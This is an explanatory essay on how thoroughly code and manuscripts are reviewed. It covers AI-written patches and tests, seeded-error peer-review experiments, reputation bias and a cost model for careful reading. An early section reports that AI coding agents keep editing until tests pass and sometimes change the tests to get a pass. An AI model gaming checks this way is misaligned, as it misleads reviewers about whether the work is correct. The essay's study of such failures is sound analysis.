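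In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 449 tasks, one AI tool wrote the code and another wrote the tests. Among patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 written with GPT-4o (33%) failed other tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers then let the coding tool revise its patches in response to the generated tests. The number of passing patches rose by 22 for each model, but the number that passed the generated tests and failed the held-back ones also rose, by 14 and 13 respectively, so more than half of the apparent improvement was spurious. The experiment had no comparison group with human-written tests, so it can't show how many of the failures came from both tools misreading a task in the same way.

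Passing tests are less informative when the author could see them, because an agent that keeps editing until everything passes will nearly always deliver a pass. Models sometimes also change the tests to get a pass, and GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* tells reviewers to block any change that weakens CI without an explicit justification.

GitHub also recommends asking for a new test that fails on the old code. This rules out tests that would pass regardless of what the code does, but it is a weak requirement. Wu and colleagues cite a benchmark of 619 tasks. The best AI test-writing set-up produced tests that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix in 59% of the tasks. In only 9% did its tests also match the benchmark's verdict on every other patch sampled for that task.

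Tests from a different model, or from a person who hasn't seen the code, are stronger evidence because they are based on a separate reading of the task. Two models may still make the same mistake if they learned from similar data, and two people may both misread an ambiguous request.

### Checks that justify reading less

With good enough checks, a reviewer doesn't have to read every line. If someone else writes tests from the shop's written rule without seeing the code, a test at £100 would probably expose the mistake, and the reviewer could reasonably spend less time on the calculation. The reviewer would still need to check that the tests cover the cases that matter and that the written rule is complete, because an independent tester can't supply a requirement that the rule leaves out. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of 300 SWE-bench tasks in which 10% of the issue descriptions lacked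 information needed for a solution, such as a required name or the exact wording of a message.

In property-based testing, the developer writes a general rule instead of individual examples, and a tool checks the code against that rule on many generated inputs. For the discount, a rule might be that no customer pays more than the full price or less than 90% of it. This would catch many arithmetic errors, including some on inputs nobody would have thought to try. But the developer's mistaken code satisfies the rule, because charging £100 for a £100 order is within the limits. A more exact rule, that every order of at least £100 gets 10% off, would catch the mistake if the tool happened to try exactly £100. So the reviewer has to check that the rule is strict enough and that the generated inputs include the boundaries.

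Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that the code meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. A reviewer who trusts the proof checker therefore has little reason to search the verified code for violations of that specification. But someone still has to confirm that the specification describes what the shop wants. If the discount rule is wrongly written as "over £100", the code can be proved to meet the specification and still give the wrong discount. Machine-checked mathematical proofs have the same problem. The proof also relies on assumptions about everything outside the verified code, such as the database and the currency conversion.

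These checks can save a lot of reading. A rule about discounts may take three lines and the code that implements it forty, so the reviewer can read the three lines closely and compare them with what the shop asked for. The reviewer still has to read the code to judge whether it is clear enough for the next developer, and many of the AI patches in METR's study fell short on code quality. A proof about the discount calculation also wouldn't show that the monthly sales report has its own copy of the old rule.

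## How closely do referees read a manuscript?

A referee has a long list of things to check and normally only the manuscript to work from, whereas a code reviewer who runs out of time can fall back on test results. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2015), in *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, searched journal guidelines and the research literature for tasks a referee might have to do when reviewing a trial that assigns patients to treatments at random. They found 205, which they condensed to 36. These include judging whether the trial adds anything new, whether the comparison group is suitable, whether the tables agree with the text and whether there is reason to suspect fraud. A referee who split five hours equally among the 36 tasks would have about eight minutes for each. One of them, evaluating the risk of bias, requires checking how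 the researchers assigned patients to groups, who knew which treatment a patient was getting, and how the analysis dealt with missing data.

Referees therefore have to choose what to check, and journals give them little help. Chauvin and colleagues asked 203 people who had refereed trials to rank the tasks. Evaluating the risk of bias came first, but only 5% of editors clearly asked for it (an instruction to "evaluate the quality of the study" was too vague to count). Editors most often asked for a recommendation on publication, which only 21% of the participants placed in the top third. More than half of the 171 journals had no guidance for referees on their websites, though some sent it privately. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* (2014) cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers said there was too little guidance on how to review.

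None of the 36 tasks on the list is to rerun the analysis or read the code behind it. The referee judges whether the authors chose an adequate statistical method, and mostly trusts that they carried it out correctly. According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3* (2008), a commentary on mistakes in published statistics, referees seldom have the data or the analysis code, and wouldn't realistically have time to check them. In one of its examples, a relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in another) of 1.07 is misprinted as 1.70, which turns a 7% increase in risk into a 70% increase. Someone would probably notice this in the main result, but a study may report dozens of such estimates, and 1.70 looks normal in a table.

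References get similar treatment. The list includes checking that the authors cite all the important studies and follow the journal's format, but not opening the cited works to see whether they support the claims, or checking that they exist. Before language models began inventing references, referees could safely assume that the cited works existed.

### Hours per review

Publons, a service on which researchers record their reviews, reported a median of five hours per review for 2016 in its *Global State of Peer Review 2018*. *Scientific sinkhole* (LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 308 reviewers about 2020 and found a median of four hours for a first review and two for a revised version. Austrian social scientists surveyed for *The political economy of academic publishing* reported an average of 7.35 hours. In a poll by the company SciPinion, the largest group (41%) spent two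 to four hours. In the study by Chauvin and colleagues, 61% of the trial referees spent more than two hours on a manuscript.

All of these figures are referees' own estimates, and people tend to overestimate how long they work. Journals can record how long they wait for a report (a median of 16.4 days in the Publons data), but as with code, presumably nobody is reading for most of that time.

The median reviewer in the survey by LeBlanc and colleagues did six first reviews and three re-reviews in 2020. The Austrian average was about seven and a half reviews a year. Reviewing is very unevenly distributed, with about 10% of the reviewers on Publons doing half of the reviews. LeBlanc and colleagues recruited mainly through social media, and 44% of their respondents were in Canada, so their sample may not be typical.

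Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated the total for 2020 with a formula from Publons. It assumes three reviews for each published article (two in the first round and one in the second) and two for each manuscript that a journal rejects after review:

4.70 million published × 3 + 3.85 million rejected × 2 = 21.8 million reviews

At six hours each, this comes to about 130 million hours. The number of published articles comes from a database, but Publons based its other assumptions on general knowledge of the industry, without specific data. If first-round reviews took four hours and second-round reviews two, as LeBlanc and colleagues' medians suggest, the total would be about 78 million hours. Either total is a great deal of unpaid work, but it amounts to only about 17 to 28 hours for each published article, including time spent on manuscripts that journals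 rejected.

Editors now find it much harder to recruit referees. They needed 1.9 invitations to get one report in 2013 and 2.4 in 2017, according to Publons. Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning* (2026) puts the current figure at 4.5, based on eight years of data from ScholarOne, Silverchair's manuscript system. NISO (2026), summarizing the same research, reports that potential reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The fall in acceptances doesn't show that those who accept read less carefully. In IOP Publishing's *State of peer review 2024* (2024), half of the respondents said they were getting more requests than three years earlier, but 54% thought they were getting the right number. AI use may have made the older figures for hours out of date, since 53% of the reviewers Silverchair surveyed said they used AI for review tasks.

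### What referees miss

Three groups of researchers in medicine have used seeded errors to measure what these hours buy.

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues invented a manuscript about a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine. They put in ten major and thirteen minor errors and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, of whom 203 replied. The referees who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for a revision found 30%, and the fifteen who recommended acceptance found 17%. Sixty-eight percent of the referees did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, which a referee can check without data or code.

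In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee (1998) and two colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers and got 221 reports. On average, the referees commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. One group did not know about the experiment and received the paper as an ordinary submission. The groups' results did not differ significantly, so knowing that the exercise was artificial seems unlikely to explain the poor results. The paper's length does not seem to explain much either. Pannell Discussions' *388. Reviewing journal articles*, a blog post, quotes BMJ editors on what appears to be the same experiment, and they describe the paper as a 600-word study.

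The largest experiment also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 609 BMJ reviewers and sent them three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. The papers were published trials of ways to organise clinical work, chosen so that a referee from any medical specialty could follow them.

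| Experiment | Reports | Major errors inserted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 (34%) |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418–522 per paper | 9 | 2.58 (29%) |
| Second paper | | 9 | 2.71 (30%) |
| Third paper | | 9 | 3.0 (33%) |

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, gives figures for individual errors. Referees were best at spotting biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients could have favoured one group. In each paper, more than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Referees were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the study's context. Houghton (2022) notes in *Keep calm and carry on* that they did even worse on minor errors,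 finding about one in five.

Schroter and colleagues accept that some referees may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper, which would make the detection rates too low. But this can only explain errors missed by referees who recommended rejection, and they found more errors than the rest. The rates were also biased upward, because some referees discovered that the papers were corrupted versions of published articles and searched harder, and because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

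Editors usually ask more than one referee. If each independently has a 29% chance of finding a given error, at least one of two referees will find it 49% of the time, and at least one of three will find it 64% of the time. As with code reviewers, the true figures are probably lower, because referees often find the same errors, such as the biased randomisation, and overlook the same obscure ones.

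### Training and extra hours

Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a full day's workshop and sent another a self-teaching package. On the next paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors and the self-taught group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Trained reviewers therefore found about one more error out of nine. They were also more likely to recommend rejection, which was the right answer: 92% of the self-taught group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained. Six months later, trained reviewers still found slightly more errors, but after adjustment for their earlier scores the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

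More hours may not help much either. In *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?*, Black, van Rooyen and colleagues (1998) looked at editors' and authors' quality ratings of 690 referee reports on BMJ submissions. Ratings rose with the time a referee spent, up to three hours, and then levelled off. In the code review experiment by Baum and colleagues, by contrast, reviewers found about one more defect for each extra quarter of an hour they spent.

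The two results conflict less than they seem to. Editors and authors rated the referee's report without knowing what the referee had overlooked, and a fourth hour might uncover another error without making the report read any better. The hours were not assigned at random either, so referees may have spent longest on the papers they found hardest to follow. Black and colleagues' finding is a reason to doubt that a five-hour review usually produces a better report than a three-hour one, but it is little evidence of how many errors each would catch.

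### Defects that stay in print

Seeded papers are unusually bad, but Chauvin and colleagues describe a study of ordinary ones. Hopewell and others compared trial reports before and after refereeing, looking for basic facts that any report of a trial should contain. One is whether the people enrolling patients could foresee which treatment the next patient would get. A doctor who could might steer sicker patients towards one group.

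Of the 93 trial reports, 38% did not describe how the researchers had generated the random sequence, and 54% did not describe how they had concealed it. Refereeing led authors to add information about concealment in only about 10% of the manuscripts. Referees asked for few changes, most of which improved the report, though some made it worse.

These omissions should be much easier to find than a wrong number, because CONSORT, a standard checklist for trials, lists the items and a referee only has to check whether the text includes them. The low rate of correction suggests that many referees do not go through a manuscript item by item. They may read it as an argument and comment on what strikes them, which would make a missing item easy to overlook.

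### Refereeing a proof

A mathematical proof is supposed to contain everything a competent reader needs to check it, so a referee could in principle verify the whole paper without a laboratory or anyone's data. But this may take weeks or months, and not all editors expect it. In *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) asked editors of mathematics journals how much of a proof a referee should check in detail, and the editors disagreed. A mathematician who uses a published theorem is therefore often relying on testimony, without being sure that anyone but the author has checked every line.

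Andersen (2017), in *On the Nature and Role of Peer Review in Mathematics*, interviewed mathematicians about how they referee. They tend to begin by asking whether the result fits with what is already known and whether the methods look strong enough to prove it. They then check line by line mostly where steps are central to the argument or seem surprising or error-prone. If a step is of a familiar kind and its conclusion is believable, they may accept it without working through the details.

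Suppose a paper claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upwards. The referee tries n = 0, 1 and 2 and gets 41, 43 and 47, all prime. The formula keeps giving primes up to n = 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. No referee would accept this claim after checking only a few cases, but a technical lemma on page 30 can also hold in every case that is easy to try and fail in one that nobody checks.

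Referees with limited time have good reason to judge steps by their conclusions, looking for false statements rather than incomplete arguments. If a conclusion is true, later work that uses it will stand even if the printed proof has a hole. But a referee's sense of what is believable comes from the same training as the author's, so a false statement that everyone in the field would expect to be true gets the least scrutiny. It can then survive for years, as did a false lemma by the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky.

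### When committees disagree

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, when Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the programme, the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (26%). In 2021 they differed on 203 of 882 (23%).

These percentages look modest only because most submissions are rejected. In 2021, each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of the papers, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, compared with the 77% expected by chance.

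Two referees can read every line of a paper, agree that it is correct and agree on its limitations, and still disagree about whether it is interesting enough for one of a limited number of places. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that they read the paper carelessly. Cortes and Lawrence later estimated that about half of the variation in the 2014 referees' scores was subjective. More careful reading would not reduce that half. It might reduce the rest, but the experiments did not record how closely anyone had read.

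Agreement among referees doesn't prove that they read closely either. On the second paper in the trial by Schroter and colleagues, 76% of the untrained referees recommended rejection, although on average they had missed almost seven of its nine major errors.

### Is refereeing meant to catch errors?

Many editors and researchers would say that the seeded-error experiments test refereeing for something it was never meant to do. They would say a referee helps an editor choose papers and helps authors improve them, but does not certify every detail. A response to Hopewell and others on The BMJ's website goes further and questions whether checking that researchers did their work correctly is a main aim of refereeing.

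In the experiments, referees were reasonably good at filtering out very bad papers. A referee can see that a paper with nine errors is poor without finding all nine. Three quarters of Schroter's untrained referees recommended rejecting the second paper. If two such referees reached their views independently, at least one would recommend rejection 94% of the time. In Baxt and colleagues' experiment, only 15 of the 199 referees who made a recommendation wanted to accept the migraine paper as it stood.

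But a filter of this kind depends on there being many errors to find. If a paper is sound except for one major flaw of average visibility, two referees who each have a 29% chance of seeing the flaw will both miss it 51% of the time. A rejected paper may also be submitted elsewhere, and Aczel and colleagues estimate that the average published manuscript has already been rejected by one journal. If the authors would respond to a rejection by sending the flawed paper unchanged to a second journal, the chance that it gets past the referees at one of the two is about 76%. If they instead correct the flaw after the first rejection, that supports the defence, since refereeing has improved the paper as intended.

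Hopewell's results support the claim that refereeing improves papers, though only modestly, since the referees asked for few changes. The experiments provide little evidence about whether referees are good at judging novelty or importance, which is a large part of what editors want from them.

The defence would be more convincing if readers shared its limited view of refereeing. In the Publons survey, 98% of researchers called peer review important or extremely important for the general quality and integrity of published work. Houghton quotes Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, as saying that a peer-reviewed paper is "in some sense blessed". A doctor who relies on a refereed trial will probably assume that somebody checked how patients were assigned. But in the experiments, most of the referees who were willing to see a trial with biased assignment published had missed the bias.

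## Does knowing the author change the review?

A reviewer who is short of time may be tempted to rely on the author's record. Knowing the author might change the verdict, so that reviewers accept work from one author that they would reject from another. It might also shorten a known author's wait, or change how closely the reviewer reads. One effect can occur without the others, since a reviewer might open a respected colleague's change first, study every line and turn it down. Researchers know much more about verdicts and speed than about how closely reviewers read.

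Well-known authors may also do better because they submit better work. A developer with years on a project knows its conventions, picks changes the maintainers want and probably introduces fewer bugs. Researchers can't distinguish this from favouritism using acceptance rates alone. To do that, they have to show reviewers the same work under different names, or with and without a name, and assign the versions at random. Several experiments have done this with manuscripts, but hardly any with code.

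### Verdicts on manuscripts

The evidence is strongest on this question, although the most famous experiment is hard to interpret. With the authors' permission, Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented names and institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". According to *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017), three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmission, which left nine papers that went through full review. The journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

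The papers had not got worse, so quality can't explain the rejections. But chance might, because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under their original authors' names for comparison. At NeurIPS, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If the journals were equally inconsistent, they would reject at least eight of nine papers only 2% of the time, and the invented names would be the more likely explanation. If their decisions were a pure lottery with an 80% rejection rate, this would happen 44% of the time. Tomkins and colleagues cite a later study that gives the lottery some support, because its reviewers agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict.

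In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had written together. Some copies named only Smith, some named only Inoua, and some named neither.

| Author named on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
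| Nobody | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

These reviewers agreed to take part before they saw any author's name, so the groups should not have differed in how keen they were to read a laureate's work. Compared with the anonymous copy, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by 17. The experiment used only one paper. Few authors are as prominent as Smith, so an ordinary good reputation probably has a smaller effect.

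Tomkins and colleagues describe an orthopaedics experiment with a similar result, in which Okike and others submitted an invented study under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 people who completed a review, those who could see the names were significantly more favourable.

Tomkins and colleagues ran an experiment on real submissions to a 2017 conference on web search and data mining. Four committee members reviewed each paper, only two of whom could see the authors' names and affiliations. For papers by famous authors, the odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high among reviewers who saw the names. The figure was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. If 30% of reviewers would recommend a paper without seeing the names, these multipliers would raise the share to 41% for famous authors,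 40% for top universities and 47% for top companies. The experiment stopped before the committee discussed the papers, so it doesn't show how many final decisions the names would have changed.

Letting reviewers bid for papers weakens this design. Those who saw the names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured top institutions. Someone who bid for a paper because they admired the author's earlier work may also have been more favourable from the start.

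The other weakness is statistical. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that the test Tomkins and colleagues used can, in some conditions, report a bias at least half the time when there is none. The test has to allow for each paper's quality, which it estimates from the reviewers who did not see the names. With only two such reviewers per paper, the estimate is noisy. If famous authors do write better papers, the test may attribute part of that difference in quality to fame, an error that random assignment was supposed to prevent.

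In an earlier experiment at the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers over two years to reviewers who either could or could not see the authors' names. According to Tomkins and colleagues, authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were, while authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way. So the benefit of being identified doesn't always increase with an author's prestige.

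Comparisons over time are weaker evidence, because the submitted papers change along with the rules. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examines 5,027 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the change. The database conference SIGMOD made the same switch, but two analyses of the same records reached opposite conclusions about whether it affected senior authors.

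### Verdicts on code

Researchers studying code review have mostly used project records. In *Code review for newcomers*, Kovalenko and Bacchelli (2018) examined 60 open-source projects, 20 each from Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt. They counted a developer as a newcomer for the first three contributions to a project.

| Group of projects | Newcomers' changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
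| Eclipse | 70% | 87% |
| OpenStack | 70% | 85% |
| Qt | 79% | 90% |

Projects were 12 to 19% less likely to merge a newcomer's change. But Kovalenko and Bacchelli cite evidence that newcomers' code contains more bugs, which might explain the whole difference. They also point out that earlier studies disagree. Bosu and Carver found that projects were less likely to merge changes from developers on the edge of the community, while Gousios and others found that outsiders' changes on GitHub were almost as likely to be merged as the core team's.

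In *How Developer Coreness Influences the Patch-Review Process*, Hechtl, Bock and colleagues studied 16 projects that take contributions by mailing list, including GCC, a widely used compiler. They measured standing on a sliding scale, by how central each developer was in a project's network of contributors. More central developers were generally more likely to get their patches accepted. But they probably also knew best what the maintainers would accept, so this result has the same problem as the merge rates.

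*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) varied the description of the author while keeping the code the same. In the study, 37 students, most of them postgraduates, reviewed six patches for a Java charting program, with up to ten minutes for each. A bug report described the author as either a senior developer on $100 an hour or a developer on $40 an hour. The students accepted 54% of the patches with the senior label and 57% of those with the junior label. They correctly judged 68% of the senior-labelled patches and 65% of the junior-labelled ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

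This is weak evidence that reputation makes no difference. If each label appeared on half of the 222 reviews, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 percentage points against the senior author to about 10 in favour. A stranger's job title and hourly rate are also a poor substitute for years of working with someone.

The paper's methods section also has problems. It opens by describing a different experiment, in which participants fixed bugs with help from a peer or from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. It names two different models of eye tracker, and it gives the patches' mean length as 11 lines and the mean number of those lines repaired as 26, so the two figures are probably swapped. The same four researchers had presented what appears to be the same experiment in *Exploring Social Signals in Code Review* (2024), whose abstract also reports no difference in acceptance.

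### Do known authors wait less?

Bosu and Carver found in 2014 that developers with a better reputation got their first feedback sooner. Hechtl and colleagues cite a 2023 study that agrees, but their own results were mixed. Central developers heard back faster in some of the 16 projects, and less central ones did in others. Kovalenko and Bacchelli found that, contrary to expectation, newcomers got their first comment sooner than other developers in 14 of 20 OpenStack projects. They found no clear difference in most Eclipse and Qt projects.

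None of these studies tested the same change under different names, so the changes themselves may explain the results. A newcomer who corrects a spelling mistake may get a quick reply because the correction takes a minute to read, while a core developer may get a quick reply because they know whom to ask.

Some projects have a rule that lets certain trusted developers merge a change before others review it, a practice Hechtl and colleagues describe under the name commit-then-review. Most open-source projects require the review first, but under commit-then-review, the author's standing changes when the review happens.

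Journals may also process papers faster when their editors know the author. Atieh and Alsabeeha (2025), in *Risk of Editorial Bias*, compared 40 clinical trials published in a leading dentistry journal, half of which had an author on the journal's editorial team. Those 20 papers took an average of 92 days from submission to acceptance, compared with 239 days for the other 20. Four of the 20 with an editorial team author took more than 120 days, compared with 18 of the others. Atieh and Alsabeeha also cite a survey of 5,468 biomedical journals, which found that papers with an editor among the authors were more likely to appear within three weeks of submission.

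Atieh and Alsabeeha cite a study of six information science journals in which the editors' advantage was larger where reviewers could see the authors' names. Editors might prepare papers that need less revision because they know what their journal wants, but that should help just as much when the names are hidden. The journals may have differed in other ways, however. Editors also have influence over the process that a respected outsider lacks, so the dentistry study is better evidence of favourable treatment for insiders than of an effect of reputation.

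### How closely do reviewers read a known author's work?

The dentistry study contains one hint that papers by editorial team members were checked less. Researchers normally register a trial publicly and state who may take part, and a referee can compare the registered criteria with those in the paper. Among registered trials, the criteria differed in 13 of 18 papers by editorial team members and in 5 of 18 other papers. Careless refereeing would explain this, but both groups reported their registered outcomes about equally often, which a referee can check in the same way. Atieh and Alsabeeha made about ten such comparisons, so a single difference is weak evidence.

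Godlee and two colleagues directly tested whether seeing the authors' names affects how many weaknesses referees find. In their seeded-error experiment at the *British Medical Journal*, some referees received the paper with the names and others without. The two groups found about the same number of weaknesses. But the experiment did not compare famous authors with unknown ones, and referees have no reason to read less when a name means little to them.

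There is good evidence that code reviewers look at information about the author. In *Beyond the Code Itself*, Ford, Behroozi and colleagues (2019) had 42 programmers from a university course wear eye-tracking glasses while viewing a contributor's GitHub profile and a small pull request for a noughts-and-crosses game. Ford and colleagues analysed the eye movements of 20 of them, who on average spent 57% of their viewing time on the code, 32% on technical information such as past contributions, and 10% on social information such as the contributor's name and picture. All 20 looked at the picture, but only one participant mentioned having considered it.

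The profile was part of the task, so it is not surprising that people glanced at the picture, and a glance doesn't show that the picture affected their decision. The results do suggest that reviewers don't report everything they look at, which is a reason for caution about surveys.

In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) asked 285 developers in the Rust programming language community how they review dependencies, the packages by other people that a program relies on. Only 24% said they always or often reviewed the code before adding or updating a package. About half (51%) said that the contributors' reputations always or often affected how carefully they reviewed. Yet only 29% said they always or often looked at who the contributors were, and a reputation can presumably affect a review only if the developer knows whose code it is.

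Hamer and colleagues then showed each developer ten names from the Rust community and asked how they would treat a change by each person. The options were to refuse the code, read every line, skim it, or not review it at all. Of the 241 developers who answered for all ten, 148 gave the same answer every time. The other 93 varied their answers by person, and said they would skim in 40% of cases and saw no need to review in 19%.

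| | Developers who treated all ten alike | Developers who made distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 148 | 93 |
| Would skim the change | 24% of answers | 40% of answers |
| Saw no need to review it | 37% of answers | 19% of answers |

This is the most direct evidence that some developers adjust their reading to the author, but it is based on what they said they would do. Some respondents also seem to have thought the question was about pull requests to their own projects, where they would read every line regardless of author. Even among the 93 who made distinctions, measures of the contributors' standing in the Rust community explained only 6% of the variation in the answers. Developers who treated all contributors alike were more likely to skip the review altogether, so a lot of this code goes unread for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Many respondents said that reviewing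 every change in every dependency was too much work.

The experiment by Yabesi and colleagues measured how students read the patches. They spent about seven minutes on each patch, whichever label it had, but when a patch was labelled senior, they looked more at the methods (named blocks of code) it was meant to repair. One would not expect this if trust made them skip the code, but the pattern is weak evidence because the sample was small and the paper's methods section is muddled.

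### Hiding the author at Google

*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest experiment on code, run at Google in early 2019. The researchers gave volunteers a browser extension that removed the author's name from the review tool and related emails. With the name hidden, 300 engineers reported on 5,217 reviews. Another 95, randomly assigned to a control group, reported on 1,935 ordinary reviews.

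When asked about the main benefit of hiding the author's name, 65 of 198 volunteers described more thorough reviews, because they could no longer rely on the author's expertise or on past experience with the author. One said that not knowing whether the author was an expert "made me pay more attention to the content". Another admitted to approving changes more readily for people they trusted, even without fully understanding the change. But 71 saw no personal benefit or weren't sure of one, and in reports filed straight after each review, the engineers said that hiding the name had made no difference to quality in 92% of cases.

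Reviewing times did not clearly support the accounts of more careful reading. With names hidden, the time spent on a review rose from 3.5 minutes before the trial to 4.4 minutes during it. In the control group it also rose, from 4.1 to 4.5 minutes. After the researchers allowed for the size of the change, the reviewer's seniority and other factors, the groups did not differ significantly. Both may have slowed down because they knew they were in a study. (These times are far below the forty minutes per change estimated earlier from Google's weekly medians, so that estimate was probably much too high for a typical review.)

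Murphy-Hill and colleagues also checked how often teams rolled back, or undid, changes after merging them. For engineers who reviewed without seeing authors' names, the odds of a rollback were about the same during the trial as before and after it. Rollbacks are a crude measure of review quality, since many defects never lead to one.

The main problem is that the extension often failed to hide who the author was. In ordinary reviews, the engineers correctly named the author 77% of the time, mostly because they recognised the part of the codebase or the kind of change. If not knowing the author made a review take 20% longer, but the author was unknown in only 23% of reviews, the average time would rise by less than 5%, which the trial could easily have missed. Murphy-Hill and colleagues decided against comparing the reviews in which engineers guessed the author with those in which they didn't,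 because the two groups differed in other ways.

In what Google calls readability reviews, a randomly assigned engineer checks that the code follows the recommended practices for its programming language. These reviewers identified the author much less often, in only about 5% of cases. But they rarely know the author anyway, so hiding the name removes little personal trust.

The claim that reviewers read less when the author has a good reputation therefore rests mainly on reviewers' own accounts. These accounts are plausible, and the reviewers have no obvious reason to admit to cutting corners. But no experiment covered here has shown developers the same code, attributed to either a colleague they trust or one they don't, and compared how many seeded errors they find.

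### Voevodsky's lemma

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, thought trust had helped a mistake in one of his papers survive for years. He tells the story in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). He wrote the flawed paper in 1992–93, and it became part of the groundwork for motivic cohomology, which brings methods from topology into algebraic geometry. From 1993 onwards, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but none noticed the mistake.

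In 1999–2000, Voevodsky lectured on the subject at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton while another mathematician, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Only then did Voevodsky discover that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications, and a corrected argument appeared in 2006.

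Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Trust, difficulty and resemblance may each have led readers to miss the mistake, and we can't tell from the story how much each one mattered. Voevodsky had only recently finished his doctorate when he wrote the paper, and the mistake came to light before he won the Fields Medal. The paper's first readers were therefore not deferring to a medallist, and the difficulty of the argument may have mattered as much as trust in its author.

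Reputation played a clearer part in another episode that Voevodsky describes. In 1998, the mathematician Carlos Simpson released a paper arguing that the main result of an article Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published about nine years earlier could not be true. Simpson had a counterexample but could not say where their proof went wrong, so other mathematicians couldn't easily tell which side was wrong. Voevodsky writes that he and Kapranov both had strong reputations by then. Other researchers avoided using the disputed result, but nobody challenged the pair on it. The two had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky believed the article was right until the autumn of 2013.

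## Why does trust reduce checking, and when is that reasonable?

A reviewer who reads a trusted colleague's code less closely saves time but lets more mistakes through. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often the colleague makes serious mistakes and how much they cost. Let p be the chance that a change contains a serious defect, and L the number of working hours people lose if the defect gets past the review. Careful reading catches a share d of such defects, skimming catches a smaller share s, and careful reading takes c more hours. It is worth the extra time if

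p × L × (d − s) > c

The left-hand side is the average number of hours that careful reading saves by catching defects that skimming would have missed.

Reading the 400-line change carefully, at 220 lines an hour, takes about 1.5 hours longer than a twenty-minute skim. Suppose careful reading catches 60% of serious defects, skimming catches 20%, and a missed defect leads to 100 hours of extra work. Careful reading then saves an average of 40 hours per defective change (100 × 0.4), so it saves time overall if p, the probability that the change has a serious defect, is above 3.75%.

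| Chance of a serious defect | Average hours saved by careful reading | Extra hours spent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 1.5 | Skim |
| 3.75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 10% | 4.0 | 1.5 | Read carefully |

These numbers are illustrative. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones, which they read at about skimming speed. With s at 35%, the threshold would rise to 6%.

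The threshold also depends heavily on L. If the change affects a page that only a few colleagues use, a missed defect might mean a loss of 10 hours, and careful reading would be worthwhile only if p were above 37.5%. If the change handles payments, a missed defect might mean a loss of 1,000 hours, and the threshold would fall below 0.4%, so the author with a 2% defect rate would need a careful review too.

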